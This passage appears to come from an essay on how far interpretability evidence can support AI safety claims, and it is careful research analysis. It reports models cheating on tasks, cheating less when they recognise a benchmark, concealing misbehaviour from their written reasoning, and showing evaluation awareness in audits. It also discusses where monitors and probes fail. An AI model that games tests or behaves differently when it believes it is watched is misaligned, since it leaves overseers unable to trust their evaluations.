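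Someone who defends surrogates can reply that researchers can use the misfit to look for dangerous inputs, by running the surrogate and the network on the same inputs and reviewing only the cases where the two disagree. In the example, 100 of 1 million inputs are dangerous. If a less accurate surrogate disagrees with the network on 1% of inputs, including the dangerous ones, reviewers have 10,000 cases to read, and 1 in 100 is dangerous. If it disagrees on half of the inputs, as one replacement model did on its harder test tokens, they have 500,000 cases to read, and only 1 in 5,000 is dangerous. So this method works for surrogates that already fit well, provided that the sample contains some of the dangerous inputs.

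### Inputs that nobody tested

A surrogate can fit every tested input and still fail in deployment, like the straight line that fitted y = x² well on [0, 1] and badly at −1. *Position*, a paper on causal inference in interpretability by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), collects examples of such failures from earlier work. Edits to a model's knowledge stopped working when someone paraphrased the question, steering vectors became miscalibrated on new kinds of input, and probes failed when the distribution changed.

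Language models may also recognise when they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative; it took a couple of days and covers a single environment. If the result holds more widely, a surrogate fitted to transcripts from tests the model can recognise will underestimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

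Interpretability may have an advantage over behavioural testing here. A model can represent a situation as a likely test without mentioning this in its output, and its activations may reveal that representation. Researchers could then suppress the representation, repeat the test and see whether the behaviour gets worse. This works only if they have found the right representation, and they usually look for one by assuming that it is a direction.

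Joshi and colleagues recommend a more general tool, the theory of transportability, which Pearl and Bareinboim developed to work out when a causal effect measured in one population will also hold in another. To apply it, researchers have to state which parts of the system differ between the two settings. Nobody has a full list of these differences for a deployed language model. Developers can easily anticipate some, such as longer conversations, access to tools or unfamiliar languages, and include them in the test, but the theory helps less with differences that nobody thought of.

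### Ties that affect the conclusion

Another objection is that many surrogates may fit equally well, as they did for the small network with 45,543 perfect explanations. In that case, a developer who finds one surrogate harmless has checked only one of the many that fit the evidence.

A tie is harmless, though, when all the tied surrogates make the same prediction about the dangerous behavior. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever A OR B is active, where A and B are two copies of the same signal that the request is harmful. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all predict that the model will refuse ordinary harmful requests, so a developer doesn't have to break the tie to make that claim. But if a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat refusals, shuts down only A, the circuit {A} predicts that the model will comply and the other two predict that it will refuse. The developer therefore has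 to break the tie before making a claim about jailbreaks.

Joshi and colleagues argue that tasks differ in how precisely a representation must be known. Knowing it up to an affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift) is enough to sort inputs into two classes. Steering a model may require only the subspace that holds the concept, but editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual element. Many tasks therefore don't require a single best surrogate.

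The most useful check on a safety claim would be to find the surrogate with the most dangerous behaviour among all those that fit within some tolerance. If even that one is harmless, it doesn't matter which surrogate is right. Researchers can do this for networks with a few neurons, where they can list every candidate. For a language model, they can at least repeat the fit with other seeds, prompts and settings and check whether the safety conclusion changes, which matters more than whether the diagram changes.

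### Three claims about refusal

The remaining premise, that researchers measured what the claim is about, fails whenever the evidence is of a different kind from the claim. Joshi and colleagues sort claims using the causal ladder, a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association (does A correlate with B?), the next is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the highest is the counterfactual (in this particular case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one.

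Their example is refusal. Let h be the activations at some layer and y the model's response, which is either a refusal or compliance. An associational claim is that the activations help to predict refusal:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y).

An interventional claim compares the usual rate of refusal with the rate when an experimenter sets the activations to a chosen value h̃, written

p(y | do(h := h̃)).

A counterfactual claim is about one prompt x₀ on which a jailbreak succeeded. The claim is that the model would have refused x₀ if its activations had been h̃, where y_{h←h̃}(x₀) denotes the response under those activations.

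| Rung | Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe predicts whether the model refuses | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Patching or steering changes the rate of refusal | Changing these activations changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the effect holds for new jailbreaks |
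| Counterfactual | A change to the activations turns one jailbroken response into a refusal | The change would have prevented this failure | The same change works on other prompts |

Activations can predict a behavior even if changing them would not change the behavior. Suppose an early layer detects a threatening tone and passes this information along two separate routes, one to the layer with the probe and the other to the components that produce the refusal. The probe would predict refusal accurately, but changing the activations it reads would not affect whether the model refuses.

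Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for claims about named activations. A researcher can test those by running the network again on the same prompt, with the same random seed, and changing one activation. Claims about concepts are harder to verify. To test whether the model would have refused "if it had recognised the harm", someone has to decide which activations amount to recognising harm and what to hold fixed while changing them.

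No rung of the ladder supports the claim a safety team would most like to make, that the model will refuse every request of a certain kind. Interventional evidence covers only the prompts in the experiment, and counterfactual evidence covers only one prompt. Higher rungs give better evidence of what an activation does, but they don't reduce the problems of rare behaviour and deployment.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models, Joshi and colleagues compared the rung of each method with the rung suggested by the claim's wording. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. Specialists may use a verb such as "encodes" by convention without meaning anything causal, so this is a count of possible misreadings rather than errors. That distinction matters less in a safety report, because many of the people who act on the report don't know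 the convention.

### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

A single confirmed case is enough to show that a network contains a dangerous mechanism. Researchers can find a candidate in the surrogate, alter it in the network itself and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Anthropic's researchers did this with a harmless mechanism when they swapped the Texas latents for California ones and the model answered "Sacramento". The finding remains valid even if the surrogate is wrong about most other things or a different surrogate describes the same mechanism in other terms.

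To show that no such mechanism exists, researchers must cover every relevant input and every part of the network that could produce the behaviour. The premises about misfit, deployment and ties therefore matter far more for a negative claim than for a positive one.

Bayes' rule gives a sense of the difference. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the network has a dangerous mechanism, and s the probability that the search would find it if it existed. Assume that researchers discard false alarms by testing each candidate in the network. If they find nothing, the probability that a mechanism exists is

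p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

With p = 10%, it falls only to 7.2% if s = 30%, but to 1.1% if s = 90%. A tool that finds three mechanisms in ten may be well worth using because its findings are reliable, but it offers little reassurance when it finds nothing.

A surrogate's fit is not an estimate of s. The surrogate in the earlier example agreed with the network on 99.99% of inputs, but s was zero because a search that looked only at the surrogate would never have found the dangerous behaviour.

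### When probes, steering and dictionaries agree

Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders all look for directions, so they can fail together, and combining them may not make up for the weakness of one. If a probe finds no direction for a concept, steering has no effect and a sparse autoencoder has no latent for it, these results are not three independent pieces of evidence that the concept is absent.

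An example is the distance code from the section on probes, in which an input's label depends only on its distance from the origin. The best linear probe predicts ½ for every input. A common way to make a steering vector is to subtract one class's average activation from the other's, but here both averages are zero, so the steering vector is zero too. A sparse autoencoder with one latent for each of the code's four directions reconstructs every point exactly, but each latent is active on both labels. Someone who checked only which latents were active would find none that indicates the label, though someone who studied how strongly they were active might notice the pattern. All three negative results have the same cause, so together they provide little more evidence than one of them would alone.

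Three methods can be much more likely to all miss a concept if they fail for the same reason. Suppose each method misses a concept 20% of the time. If the misses were independent, all three would miss it 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that half of each method's misses are concepts that are not directions, which all three miss, and that the rest are independent. All three then miss a concept about 10% of the time, more than twelve times as often.

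Joshi and colleagues use the example of two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. The filings look the same, weigh the same and feel the same when picked up, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, agreement between interpretability methods does not confirm anything about a property that none of them can detect.

Positive agreement is stronger evidence because steering, unlike probing, is an intervention. A direction that both predicts and produces refusal gives some control over refusal. It may still combine several concepts, or change the output by a route that the model does not normally use. And if the probe and the steering vector come from the same contrasting prompts, both can pick up the same misleading cue, as the deception probes did when they learned to detect whether an answer followed its instructions.

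A second method adds the most evidence when it would fail under different conditions from the first. A non-linear probe trained on the same labels as a linear probe relaxes the assumption that concepts correspond to linear directions, but it inherits any errors in the labels. A behavioural test needs neither linear directions nor labelled activations, although its results can mislead if the model detects the test and behaves differently. Agreement between a probe and a behavioural test is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between a probe and a steering vector made from the probe's own training data.

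### Internal evidence in two system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, includes analyses of the model's internals alongside behavioural tests. According to *Section 4b*, part of a summary of the card, researchers used sparse autoencoder latents for chosen concepts to monitor transcripts from training. *Section 4a*, from the same summary, reports that representations of rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation were regularly active while the model misbehaved, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them. Overall, the assessment found no coherent misaligned goals, although the remaining risks were not negligible.

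These two results need different support. The finding about concealment is positive, so it depends mostly on whether the latents measure what their labels suggest. A latent labelled "concealment" could be active because the model is hiding something, or because a transcript about breaking a rule resembles the texts on rule-breaking that the label was based on. Its activity is associational evidence. To get interventional evidence, researchers would have to suppress the latent and see whether the model concealed less. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 card for Mythos 5 that its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive. The same question arises there, because an active latent alone cannot justify the word "aware".

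The search found no misaligned goals, but concluding that the model has none would require all five premises. Latents for chosen concepts can reveal only those concepts, and a latent for a general concept can fail to activate on a special case that has its own latent. The summary's wording is appropriately limited to what the search found.

The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, uses internal evidence to assess the tests. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 received such a score on 43% of transcripts,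 compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

This scale partly checks that the measurement fits the claim, because it does not count a state that is merely present. But the judge infers the connection from the readouts, and only an intervention could show that the model would have chosen differently without the awareness. A score of 1 means that the state is "absent from the readouts". Concluding that it is absent from the model would also require the premises about misfit and ties.

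The 43% is also evidence against the premise that results carry over to deployment. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The size could matter a good deal. Suppose a model cheats on 34% of tasks when it suspects nothing and on 7% when it suspects a test, as Fable 5.2 did without and with the added line. If it suspects a test in 43% of an audit's transcripts, the audit will observe cheating in about 22% of them. Users whose tasks never raise the suspicion would see cheating in 34%, about one and a half times as often. This is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because the audit and the cheating experiment used different tasks.

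Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from misalignment at "low" for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating but calls such judgements "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then decides. Two months earlier, Anthropic had raised the rating from "very low" to "low" for Mythos 5.1, citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents were evidence about how models behaved. Internal evidence seems to be one input among several in these cards, and that is about as much reliance as it can justify. Readers can't tell from a rating how much the readouts contributed to it or what result would have changed it.

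### Judging tools by their results

Some researchers would say this argument sets the wrong standard. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, Nanda and colleagues proposed judging methods by how well they do on defined tasks. As Joshi and colleagues summarise the position, researchers should choose proxy tasks on which success would mean progress towards the ultimate goal, then trust measured outcomes on those tasks over internal scores such as reconstruction error, sparsity or readability. Barez and colleagues count this approach as one of six orientations in current research, alongside the more ambitious aim of understanding a network completely.

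The reply is persuasive because a monitor that catches 90% of sabotage attempts in realistic trials would be useful whether or not the direction it reads is the network's own variable for sabotage. A developer who makes only that claim doesn't need a unique surrogate and doesn't have to establish what the direction represents. Researchers can also use this approach to estimate s, the chance that a search finds a mechanism that exists, by fine-tuning hidden behaviours into models and measuring how many an auditor finds with a given tool.

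Such estimates need large samples. If auditors find 9 of 10 planted behaviours, the best estimate of s is 90%, but the true rate could be as low as 61% and still be within the usual 95% limit. A search that finds nothing lowers a 10% probability to 1.1% if s is 90%, but only to 4.2% if s is 61%. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training, and nobody has a collection of those to compare them with.

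Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy is informative only if it depends on structure that also matters outside the proxy. They cite the failure of probes built on sparse autoencoders when the distribution changed, and conclude that the pragmatist needs identifiability. That conclusion is too strong, because a monitor that has worked on ten unfamiliar kinds of sabotage gives some reason to expect that it will work on an eleventh, even if nobody can say which variable it reads. But they are right that the pragmatic approach depends almost entirely on the premise about deployment. When a monitor fails on a new kind of input, someone who knows which assumption it relied on is more likely to predict the next failure.

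*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a benchmark of usefulness needs a comparison and an estimate of uncertainty. If auditors who only read transcripts also find 9 of the 10 planted behaviours, the test gives no evidence that the interpretability tool helped. With that comparison in place, the pragmatic standard seems better for choosing between tools, but a good detection rate still doesn't justify the claim that a network contains nothing to detect.

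### Bounding the misfit by proof

An average error cannot exclude a rare behaviour, but a limit on the worst error can. Let f(x) be a score for how dangerous the network's output is on input x, and g(x) the surrogate's prediction of that score. Suppose someone proves that

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in some set of inputs,

and that g(x) is below τ − ε on the whole set. Then f(x) is below τ on the whole set. It no longer matters whether some other surrogate fits equally well, because the result is about the network itself.

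For example, the least-squares line for the curve y = x² on [0, 1] is x − 1/6, with a worst error of 1/6. The line never rises above 5/6 on that interval, so the curve never rises above 1. A few lines of calculus prove this for infinitely many inputs at once, but the proof doesn't cover x = −2, where the output is 4. A safety claim based on this kind of proof still depends on choosing a set that includes the deployment inputs and a score that captures the danger.

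In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues applied the idea to small transformers with one layer, which had attention but no MLP and whose task was to output the largest of a few numbers. The simplest way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on every input. This is feasible for four numbers with 64 possible values each, which give about 16.8 million inputs. It is not feasible for text, since 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts. A compact proof uses an account of how the network works to guarantee a minimum accuracy with far less computation.

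Gross, Agrawal and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees. Such proofs are a demanding test of a surrogate because they have to cover whatever an explanation leaves out.

The main obstacle was the part of the network that no explanation covers. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 small errors, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If the errors are unrelated, their sum will usually be around 0.1 or less, but a proof that uses no information about their pattern has to allow for a sum as large as 1. In a deep network, later layers can also amplify the errors of earlier ones, and the guarantee soon becomes too loose to use.

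The correct answer is also exactly defined when the task is to find the largest of four numbers. Nobody has an equally exact definition of deception, so it is unclear what a proof of honesty would have to prove. These proofs also guarantee average accuracy over the possible inputs, so even a guarantee of 99.99% would allow the model to fail on 1 input in 10,000.
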